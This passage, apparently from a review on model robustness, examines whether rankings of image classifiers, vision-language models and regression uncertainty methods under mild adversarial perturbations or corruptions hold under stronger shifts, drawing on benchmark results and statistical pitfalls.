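Mania and Sra's argument applies to deep networks because it depends only on whether each model's answers are right or wrong. But checking its conditions requires labelled examples from the shifted distribution, and anyone who has those can rank the models on them directly. The argument also assumes the models are similar. Mania and Sra do not know whether this similarity comes from the training data, the types of model or something else, so they cannot tell in advance which new models will share it.

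## Does robustness to small adversarial perturbations predict robustness to larger ones?

The Gaussian analysis by Miller and colleagues assumes a shift in a random direction. An adversary instead studies one particular model and picks a change that makes it fail. The change can be no larger than a limit called the perturbation budget, epsilon.

Random tests can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, while an adversary searches for one directly. An adversarial test therefore counts an image as correct only if no permitted change fools the model.

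The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it is the largest change to any single colour value. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so researchers often write limits on $\ell_\infty$ size as fractions such as 8/255.

### A curve that can only fall

Let $d_f(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes model $f$ misclassify input $x$, with $d_f(x)=0$ if the model is already wrong. The robustness curve over $n$ test inputs is

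$$\rho_f(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[d_f(x_i) > \varepsilon\big],$$

the share of inputs whose smallest harmful perturbation exceeds the budget. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the curve can never rise. A model with 60% accuracy at 8/255 has at least 60% at 4/255. Average accuracy under ordinary shifts comes with no such guarantee, as Yang and Bos's car detectors showed by doing better in heavier snow.

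A model's robust accuracy at a large perturbation budget guarantees at least that accuracy at smaller budgets. But 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 implies only that accuracy at 8/255 is between 0 and 60%.

Robustness also weakens a lot from one norm to another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by up to $a$ produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size of up to $\sqrt{3072}\,a$, or about $55a$. A model that withstands every $\ell_2$ perturbation up to 0.5, a standard budget, is therefore guaranteed to withstand $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only up to about 2.3/255.

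A model's accuracy under attack falls as the perturbation budget grows, but this doesn't limit how the ranking of two models can change. Suppose the smallest perturbation that causes an error is 1.5 for every input to model P, while for model Q it is 0.5 for half the inputs and 2.5 for the rest. P's accuracy is then 100% at a budget of 1 and 0% at a budget of 2, while Q's is 50% at both. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) uses a toy data set with this pattern. It also proves that, for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more accurate throughout the first set and the other throughout the second.

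### Crossings among real defences

Reversals in accuracy ranking are easiest to find between an ordinary model and one trained on perturbed images (adversarial training). In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 16 models with 15 attacks. On clean CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network got 92.6% right, and two adversarially trained ones, PGD-AT and TRADES, got 87.3% and 84.9%. Under one of the stronger attacks, with a perturbation size of 8/255, the order reversed, with accuracies of 0%, 48.3% and 56.8%, respectively.

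Ordinary models generally classify clean images more accurately than robust models do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with the best ordinary ones and found that the robust models trailed by 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Miller and colleagues exclude adversarial perturbations from their linear trends because ordinary training gives little or no adversarial robustness at any level of clean accuracy. A linear trend can still appear when both axes measure adversarial robustness. Across 706 models, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a nearly perfect one between robustness on original images and robustness on shifted images. Because that trend concerns changes in the images under attack, it doesn't show whether robustness to small perturbations predicts robustness to larger ones.

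PGD-AT and TRADES, both trained for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, swapped ranks a second time at larger budgets. TRADES was still ahead at 0.05 (about 13/255) but behind at 0.15 (about 38/255). This second swap has limited practical importance because, according to Carlini and colleagues, a budget of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, an adversary can turn any image solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing.

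Carlini and colleagues had already recommended plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget, partly as a check on the attack. If accuracy rises with the budget, the attack is probably faulty. The advice spread slowly. Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for only one budget.

Risse and colleagues also found crossings at budgets that researchers commonly use. The table converts their error rates on CIFAR-10 into accuracies.

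| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |

The rank correlation between robustness at perturbation sizes of 1/255 and 8/255 is only 0.30, and the model that is best at 1/255 scores 19 points below the best model when both are tested at 8/255. Between 4/255 and 8/255, the correlation is 0.90 and the same model is best at both sizes. These correlations are rough because they come from only five models, but a 19-point gap is large.

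The ranking also depended on the norm used to measure distance. One model beat another at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 but lost to it at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, both typical choices. This can happen with linear classifiers because switching norms stretches each model's curve horizontally by a factor that depends on its weights, and unequal stretching can make two curves cross or stop them from crossing.

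### Training for one budget

Developers usually train a defence against perturbations up to a fixed size, and its accuracy can collapse on slightly larger ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) compares standard adversarial training, which keeps that maximum size fixed, with training that raises it gradually. On handwritten digits, a model trained at 0.3 got 91% right at that size, compared with 94% for one whose training maximum rose from 0.3 to 0.4. At 0.4, the accuracies were 15% and 90%. Accuracy at 0.3 correctly predicted which model would do better at 0.4, but not that its lead would grow from three points to 75.

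A second comparison in the same paper does contain crossings:

| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| Raised from 8/255 to 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| Raised from 8/255 to 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Training with perturbations up to 32/255 raises accuracy at that size by 15 points but lowers accuracy on clean images by 54 points. Few developers would accept that tradeoff, even though the resulting model has the highest accuracy in the last column.

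*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) proposes the stability constant as a measure of such sharp drops in accuracy. It is the largest change in accuracy per unit of attack strength between an attack the developer trained for and others of similar strength. On the digits, the change from 0.3 to 0.4 gives 7.6 for the fixed budget and 0.4 for the rising one. Computing the constant requires tests on both sides of the training budget, so it can reveal a drop beyond that budget only after someone has tested stronger attacks.

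### Thirty defences along the whole curve

The most detailed evidence comes from *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 defended models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, under four norms, with 1,000 images per test. It used several minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change to each image that causes a misclassification instead of testing a fixed budget. The smallest change found by any attack gives an estimate of $d_f(x)$ for that image, and these estimates together give the whole curve.

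They also ran AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind a widely used leaderboard, at ten budgets to see how much model rankings depend on the budget. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under $\ell_\infty$, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two. These counts cover the whole range of budgets, so some of the movement may come from budgets below the standard one.

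Two pairs of models show more clearly that a lead at the standard budget can disappear at a larger one. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations had 70.3% accuracy at the standard $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for one trained against three norms together, but the second model overtook the first at a larger budget. On ImageNet, one model led another by 54.1% to 45.3% at the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 but fell behind at a larger one. The original leads are too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.5 points at these accuracies. The ImageNet pair is the only case Scionis and colleagues report in which an $\ell_\infty$ order reverses only beyond the standard budget. In other pairs, the order never changes. For example, the CIFAR-10 model trained against three norms was less accurate than the best $\ell_\infty$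 defence at every $\ell_\infty$ budget.

They then rank the models without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest $d_f(x)$ that any model achieves, which gives the curve of an imaginary model as robust on each image as the best real one. They call this curve the defence frontier. Their Defense Optimality Index is

$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{area under } \rho_f}{\text{area under the frontier}}.$$

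The area under a robustness curve equals the average of $d_f(x)$ over the images, so the index compares average distances. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models under the $\ell_2$ norm.

| Model | Norms in training | Accuracy at 0.5 | Rank | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | $\ell_2$ | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C2 | $\ell_2$ | 73.4% | 2 | 70.4% | 4 |
| C19 | $\ell_\infty$ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
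| C8 | $\ell_1$ | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| C9 | $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

Over all 20 models, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.80 between accuracy at 0.5 and the index. C8 and C9 account for most of the disagreement. C11 ranks first on both measures, so either one would identify the same best model.

The norm matters more here than the budget. The model with the highest index under $\ell_\infty$ ranks 16th under $\ell_2$, and C8 ranks first under $\ell_1$ but 16th under $\ell_\infty$.

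### Close scores, weak attacks and averages

Some of these rank changes mean little because the models' accuracies are so close. At the standard $\ell_2$ budget on ImageNet, five of the ten models have accuracies between 1.0% and 4.8%. The lowest two, at 1.0% and 1.6%, differ by six images, and their one-sigma intervals overlap. As the budget grows, every model's accuracy approaches zero, so more models have similar scores. The best models can also be close. Under $\ell_\infty$ at 4/255, the top ImageNet model leads the next by one image. Counting how many places models move gives these small differences the same weight as the 11-point lead that later reversed.

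Weak attacks are a more serious problem. An attack that finds a harmful change of size 0.7 proves that $d_f(x)$ is at most 0.7, but a better attack might find one of size 0.3. The measured curve is therefore only an upper bound on the true one, and two measured curves can cross because the attack worked better on one model than on the other.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how loose this bound can be in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They attacked 42 pretrained image models with 10 search steps and then with 200, keeping epsilon fixed. One model's survival rate, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct, fell from 60.1% to 8.4%. Another's fell by only 2 points, and 17 of the models lost at least 20 points. Survival after 10 steps was almost uncorrelated with the later loss (rank correlation −0.006). An attack's measured strength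 can also depend on the software used to run it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored attacks by how closely they matched the best known results, and the same attack scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another.

The bound seems much tighter for the 30 defences. Tripling the search effort, from 4,000 to 12,000 passes through the model, did not change the ranking by index in six of eight combinations of norm and data set, and changed it only slightly in the other two. Accuracy at the standard budgets fell by a few points at most. However, all the attacks use the model's gradients, so a defence that obscures its gradients could still look stronger than it is.

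Scionis and colleagues suggest using the bound to save effort. If a new model's curve after a quick search is already below an established model's curve after a full search, they reject the new model, since more searching can only lower its curve. This is sound as long as the full search was nearly exhaustive. Otherwise, a better attack could lower the established model's curve too.

Like the corruption error, the index can hide crossings, even though it was created partly to deal with them. Models P and Q get the same index because both have an average distance of 1.5. C8 has a higher index than C2 even though its accuracy at 0.5 is 11 points lower, so C8 must be more accurate than C2 at some other budgets, but the index doesn't show which. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of using areas and advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their application.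 The area also extends to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. That budget depends on the hardest image to attack and the models in the pool, and it may be well beyond any realistic threat.

Averages of this kind have already misdirected research on certified defences, which come with a proven lower bound on $d_f(x)$ instead of an estimate from attacks. In randomised smoothing, a model classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p > 0.5$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation with $\ell_2$ norm below the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change it. Researchers often compare methods by their average radius, which they set to zero for inputs the model gets wrong.

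In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Sun, Mao and colleagues point out that raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% increases the radius about as much as raising it from 50% to 76%. A method can therefore improve its average radius by increasing the radius on easy images, even if it fails on hard ones. On CIFAR-10, the newer methods they tested did worse than plain training on noisy images at small radii and better only at fairly large ones. They also surveyed papers from 2020 to 2024 and found seven that claimed the best result based on this average without improving accuracy at every radius.

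## What can controlled corruption experiments show, and what can they not?

One way to study how rankings change with the degree of shift is to corrupt test images in fixed steps. A program can draw snow onto a photograph without changing anything else, whereas real weather, as in Yang and Bos's snowy drives, changes several things at once.

### What control buys

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) turns ten short driving videos into 600 corrupted ones by applying 12 types of corruption at five severity levels. Each corrupted frame matches its clean original pixel by pixel, and the data include the settings used for each corruption, such as the angle of the rain. If a detector finds a car in the clean frame but misses it in the foggy copy, the fog caused the miss. A clean image's label also applies to its corrupted copies, so in ImageNet-C one labelled photograph gives 75 labelled test cases.

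Testing every model on the same images makes comparisons more precise. Suppose models A and B see the same 1,000 images. Both are right on 720, only A is right on 80, and only B is right on 40. A leads by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. If each model had seen a different set of 1,000 images, the standard error would have been about 1.9 points, and the same lead would be much less convincing.

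One clear reversal in a controlled corruption experiment refutes the claim that models always keep the same ranking as corruption gets stronger. Dünkel and colleagues found that rankings changed across seven levels of contrast reduction. Reducing contrast involves no randomness, so chance differences in the corruption can't explain those changes.

A ranking reversal in a corruption experiment does not show how often rankings reverse in deployment. Researchers choose the corruptions by hand, and nobody knows how well their choices represent the corruption that occurs in deployment. A large test set can also be less varied than its size suggests. DRIVE-C has 78,080 frames, but they all come from ten scenes of about four seconds each, so even a very precise result might not hold on other roads.

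### More severe damage is not always harder

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It used 42 corruptions at three severity levels each and seven with no severity levels, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The main results cover nine of the models on two sets of questions: MMBench, where the answer usually depends on the picture, and MMMU-Pro, where models can often reason their way to an answer without it.

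Mild glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points on average. Severe darkening, which leaves a tenth of the original brightness, lowered it by only 1.6 points. Turning the picture upside down lowered it by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 corruptions caused at their highest severity. A suite of "mild" corruptions can therefore include some that are harder for these models than most "severe" ones.

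Even within one type of corruption, higher severity does not always make a task harder for a model. Saxena and colleagues checked, for each pair of model and corruption, whether the loss of accuracy ever shrank from one severity level to the next higher one. It did for 30.2% of pairs on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. The average rank correlation between severity and accuracy loss was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

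Some of these violations are probably noise. If a corruption did no harm, the three measured losses would fall in a random order, and five of the six possible orders count as a violation. If two thirds of the corruptions were harmless and the rest did steadily more harm as severity increased, the violation rate would be about 56% and the average correlation about 0.33, almost exactly the figures for MMMU-Pro. The actual share of harmless corruptions appears to be smaller, but half of the severe settings on MMMU-Pro lowered a model's score by no more than one point, or about five of the benchmark's 532 questions. Even removing the picture lowered scores by only 11.9 points there, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

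Saxena and colleagues fixed the random seeds, which makes their result repeatable. But a different sample of questions or a different draw of noise could still change which of two small losses is larger, so fixed seeds don't establish their claim that the violations reflect true model behaviour.

The glass blur result is harder to dismiss. As the severity level rose, the Qwen models lost fewer points on MMBench (7.0, 5.6 and 4.1), and so did the InternVL models (9.8, 8.3 and 7.1). Glass blur rearranges small patches of the image as well as blurring it, and according to the published settings, only the width of the blur changes between levels. A wider blur may smooth over the scrambled patches, making the "severe" version easier to read.

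Some measures can't reveal this problem. DRIVE-C gives each video a "sensor health" score, which Aher calculates from the severity setting and a fixed weight for each corruption. The score therefore has to fall as severity rises, whatever the damage does to a model, though Aher takes its steady fall as confirmation that the score is well ordered.

### Calibrating the levels

Researchers can try to make severity levels comparable by measuring how much each one changes the image. Zhang and colleagues did this for six corruptions of their own, such as dead pixels and missing scan lines. Before testing any model, they used 500 images to adjust the settings until the PSNR was around 25 decibels at level 1 and around 12 to 14 at level 5, close to the range in ImageNet-C.

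Corruptions at the same level still weren't equally hard for the classifiers. At level 5, patch masking has a lower PSNR than Gaussian noise (11.8 compared with 13.4), so it changes the pixels more. But the three classifiers got 47% to 54% of the masked images right and only 5% to 9% of the noisy ones. Ranking the corruptions by SSIM, the other similarity measure, correctly places noise as more damaging than patch masking, but puts patch masking and JPEG compression in the wrong order.

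How hard a corruption is also depends on the task. On ImageNet, the ten corruptions had the same order of difficulty for all three classifiers, with patch masking the easiest. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the easiest corruption was fog for one classifier and a regular grid of missing pixels for the other two. All three classifiers use the same version of CLIP to process the image, so the order might vary even more among classifiers with less in common.

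### When the damage removes the answer

A corruption is supposed to leave the right answer unchanged, but the most severe corruptions may make that answer impossible to determine from the image. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet-C to test methods for removing a concept from a vision model's internal representation. They left out severity level 5 because it often hides the object. They judged this by looking at the images themselves and report no test with human viewers. Zhang and colleagues kept level 5 but set it so that accuracy stayed above chance. This rules out a complete collapse in accuracy, although many individual images could still be unreadable.

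Unreadable images can shrink or reverse one model's lead over another. Suppose corruption completely hides the object in 40% of the images, and models A and B get 90% and 80% of the others right. If both fail on the hidden objects, they score 54% and 48% overall, so A's lead shrinks from ten points to six. If B instead guesses a quarter of the hidden objects correctly from the background, it scores 58% and overtakes A, even though it is still worse at recognising visible objects.

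### An average can favour some kinds of damage

Even if every level were well chosen, an average over 15 corruptions could give some kinds of damage too much influence. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how far robustness to one corruption comes with robustness to another. Their robustness score $R_c$ is a model's accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. They train one network on clean images only, one partly on images with corruption $c_1$ (called $m_1$) and one partly on images with corruption $c_2$ (called $m_2$). The overlapping score is

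$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{clean}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{clean}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{clean}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{clean}}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction divides the benefit of training on the other corruption by the benefit of training on the tested one. For example, if training on noise raises the robustness score under noise from 0.4 to 0.8, and training on blur raises it to 0.6, the fraction for noise is one half. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption protects fully against the other, and a score of 0 means that it gives no protection on average.

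The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression in ImageNet-C overlap strongly, and the pattern was very similar for two network architectures. Laugros and colleagues then compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four versions known to do well on the benchmark. The table gives their average corruption errors (lower is better). "Border" paints over the edges of the picture and "obstruction" covers a square inside it, and neither overlaps with any ImageNet-C corruption.

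| Training | Noises, blurs, pixelation (8) | Other ImageNet-C corruptions (7) | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

The four methods improve on ordinary training by 10 to 22 points on the first group and 5 to 10 on the second. Which model ranks higher can depend on how the two groups are weighted. ANT does better than AugMix by 6 points on the first group and worse by 3 on the second, so it has the better average if the first group gets more than a third of the weight, and in ImageNet-C that group gets more than half.

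The ranking of the five models nearly reverses on corruptions outside ImageNet-C. DeepAugment has the lowest average error over the benchmark's 15 corruptions but the highest error under both border and obstruction. The rank correlation between the ImageNet-C average and the border error is −0.7. Because these are different kinds of damage, the reversal isn't evidence about what happens as one kind gets stronger. It does show that a model described as "robust to corruptions" may be robust only to those in the benchmark.

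### From artificial damage to natural shifts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues ran the largest test of whether robustness to artificial damage carries over to real data. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings, producing about a billion predictions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 trained or built for robustness and 30 trained on far more data. The artificial shifts included 38 corruptions, images redrawn in the style of paintings, and adversarial perturbations. The seven natural shifts came from new test sets such as ImageNet-V2, neighbouring video frames and a collection of deliberately difficult photographs.

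They compared the models by effective robustness, which adjusts for a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. No single artificial test consistently predicted robustness to all the natural shifts. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur was among the better predictors for re-collected data sets, but models trained on brightness changes or blur gained little on those data sets.

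The narrow range of values limits what the 0.24 correlation can show, since few models had any effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the largest value that Taori and colleagues highlight is 2.1 points. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 test images, so chance alone can move a score by about half a point. The low correlation is good evidence that large gains on corruptions did not bring large gains on ImageNet-V2, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated.

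Robustness appeared to carry over to video frames by one measure but not by another. On one of the two video sets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning that they lost less accuracy than expected. Taori and colleagues also calculated relative robustness, the accuracy that an altered model gains on shifted data over the unaltered one. For adversarially trained ResNet-50s, this was −8.5 points on the same set, so a developer who chose them for their effective robustness would have got more errors there than with the unaltered model.

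Extra training data was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. On ImageNet-V2, it reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points at best. One network trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below the accuracy expected from the trend among standard models.

### A test set filtered against one model

The difficult photographs come from ImageNet-A, a set of web images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Plotted against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, accuracy on this set bends sharply at the ResNet-50. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. For more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

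The filter explains the bend. Suppose models A and B each classify 80% of all images correctly, and half of B's mistakes are on images A also gets wrong. On the images A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate overall. A model much weaker than A would probably fail on most of these images too, while a stronger one would be the most likely to get them right. Someone who saw only the models below the bend would think ImageNet-A was a shift so extreme that every model fails on it.

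Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering against a model doesn't necessarily produce a harder shift. They point to a similar case in language, a common-sense test called Swag that was also filtered this way. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

### What later studies found

Later results are mixed. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) studied segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image, using models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The models' average performance under artificial corruptions at severity 3 correlated very strongly with their performance on ACDC, a dataset of real driving images taken in bad conditions. Performance under the worst artificial corruption correlated even more strongly. The paper concludes that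 researchers need not collect real shifted images.

This doesn't contradict Taori and colleagues, because the segmentation study compares raw performance. If clean performance correlated at 0.95 with both the artificial and the real test, the two tests would correlate at about 0.90 even if they had nothing else in common. Artificial damage can therefore help rank models by overall quality and still be a poor guide to which training method adds robustness. The study used only one severity level for this comparison, so it does not show whether the ranking holds as the damage grows.

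*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports that vision transformers trained in different ways ranked differently on ImageNet-C than under natural shifts. On ImageNet-C, a fine-tuned model scored 75.5%, one trained from scratch scored 72.2%, and three trained by distillation scored between 70.7% and 71.2%. The paper treats the mismatch cautiously because the evidence includes only one fine-tuned model and one trained from scratch.

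Robustness gained from more realistic artificial images may carry over better to real shifts. In a test of one network, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of their generated images and ordinary ImageNet images. It improved on real shifted photographs without a significant loss on the original test set.

### Lucky winners

Some apparent reversals come from picking the model that scores highest under mild corruption. If ten equally good models with a true accuracy of 80% are each tested on 1,000 images, chance moves each score by about 1.3 points. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 81.9% on average. When that model is tested on new, severely corrupted images, it will on average do no better than the other nine. The stronger shift then seems to have erased its lead, which was only due to chance.

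Real differences between models weaken this effect but don't remove it. If true accuracies in the group have a standard deviation of one point and chance error has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, a model that scores three points above the average is probably only about 1.2 points better than average.

Using the same photographs at every severity can create the opposite error. A model that happens to suit those 1,000 photographs at severity 1 is likely to suit them at severity 5 as well, which makes the ranking look more stable than it is. A researcher can avoid both errors by splitting the photographs in half, choosing the best-scoring model on one half at severity 1, and then measuring its lead on the other half at severities 1 and 5.

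### Floors and ceilings

A fixed lead on the probit scale amounts to fewer percentage points when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A lead of 0.3, for example, is 11.8 points when the weaker model gets 50% right, but only 1.1 points at 98% and 2.0 points at 2%. Whether a gain "carries over" therefore depends on whether it is measured in probits or percentage points.

Sampling noise can also easily hide small differences between models. Suppose the true accuracies of a group of models under mild and severe damage are perfectly correlated, and each model is tested on 1,000 images at each level. Under mild damage, the models score around 98%, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.44 points, which is also the standard error of each score. Under severe damage, they score around 50%, with a true standard deviation of 5 points and a standard error of 1.6. The measured scores would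 correlate at only about 0.67.

This may explain part of the weak link between clean and noisy scores in Zhuo and colleagues' study, but not the 34-point loss from choosing the best clean score.

### Why some studies find stable rankings and others find reversals

Rank correlation across a wide pool of models can be high even when the best few change places. Suppose that 20 models keep their order under severe corruption, except that the top four reverse theirs. Spearman's correlation across all 20 is still 0.985, which would suggest a stable ranking, but among the top four it is −1.

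The results of Saxena and colleagues contain a less tidy version of this. One of their corruptions, upsampling, enlarges the picture by interpolation, by a factor of 1.5 at the mildest level and 6 at the most severe. Subtracting the published losses from each model's clean accuracy on MMBench gives these scores:

| Model | Mild | Rank | Severe | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.4% | 1 | 60.0% | 3 |
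| Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.1% | 2 | 61.3% | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 85.8% | 3 | 62.1% | 1 |
| Molmo2-8B | 84.9% | 4 | 54.5% | 8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 84.6% | 5 | 57.5% | 4 |
| Molmo2-4B | 84.4% | 6 | 55.4% | 7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 83.4% | 7 | 57.2% | 5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.8% | 8 | 53.2% | 9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 82.4% | 9 | 55.7% | 6 |

The rank correlation between scores under mild and severe damage is 0.67. The same three models lead at both levels, but in opposite order. Under severe damage, the model that won under mild damage scores 2.1 points below the best model, a difference of about 18 of 869 questions. The one-sigma interval for each score is about 1.7 points. The mild test reliably identifies the Qwen family here, but is much less helpful for choosing a model within that family.

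Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which models they compare and how they count changes in ranking. Miller and colleagues found straight-line relationships in pools of models that ranged from poor to excellent, and Taori and colleagues' ordinary models ranged from AlexNet to the much more accurate EfficientNet. Studies that report frequent reversals often compare only a few strong models, or count any two models trading ranks as a change.

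The range of models compared doesn't fully explain why rankings change. The ranking of Galil and colleagues' 525 classifiers still changed a lot at the hardest level, where every score was close to chance. The ranking of Laugros and colleagues' five models reversed under border damage because the training methods that helped with noise and blur didn't help with covered edges.

### Designing a test for reversals

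An experiment that could separate real reversals from these artefacts would need at least the following:

- Several training runs of each method, all completed. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, one distilled model gained 6.1 points on ImageNet-C between an early stop and the end of its training. That is more than the gap of about 4.5 points between the distilled models and the fine-tuned one.
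- Separate data for choosing and testing. Zhang and colleagues looked for a subset of their classifiers' internal features that would hold up better under damage. They chose its size on training images, reported results on test images and repeated the fitting with three random seeds. They also checked that their measure of fragility still worked when they left out one type of corruption.
- An interval for the difference between two models at each level, with an allowance for the number of comparisons. Forty models form 780 pairs. If all 40 were equally good at both levels and the tests were independent, 95% intervals would show about one "significant" reversal by chance.
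- A check that people can still find the right answer at every level. Taori and colleagues used natural test sets whose labels humans had reviewed, and cite evidence that people are about as accurate on ImageNet-V2 as on ImageNet. An automatic filter is cheaper, but it can favour models that resemble the filter, as CLIP may have benefited in Dünkel and colleagues' benchmark.

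## What can be claimed about shifts stronger than those tested?

Even with all these safeguards, an experiment tests only the strengths of shift it includes. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) examined what happens beyond that range. Its models predict a number, such as the strength of concrete or the output of a power plant, with a 95% prediction interval. Coverage, the share of test points whose interval contains the true value, should be 95%.

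### Three rungs of a ladder

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. For each dataset they picked a variable along which real use would differ from training, such as the age of the concrete, and built three tests:

- No shift: they split the data at random.
- Soft shift: high values of the variable are rare in training and common in the test. A row one standard deviation above the mean has an 18% chance of going into the training data, and a row one standard deviation below it has an 82% chance.
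- Hard shift: the training data stop at a threshold and the test data lie beyond it. The models learn from concrete up to 28 days old, for example, and predict the strength of older concrete.

Two datasets have a different kind of hard shift, in which the relation between inputs and answers changes even though most of the inputs still resemble those seen in training. In one, jet engines develop a fault that the training engines never had. In the other, an air-quality sensor calibrated before December stays in use through the winter.

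Four of the methods use conformal prediction. They set aside some labelled training data, measure the model's errors on it, and widen every prediction interval enough to cover 95% of those cases. This guarantees 95% coverage on new data as long as the new data resemble the data set aside. The table shows results for five of the 12 methods, averaged over the datasets. Interval width is given as a share of the predicted quantity's full range.

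| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, conformal | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Five neural networks combined | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Quantile trees, conformal | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Single-value trees, conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| NGBoost (trees that predict a mean and a spread) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |

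Without shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test points on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage was between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval.

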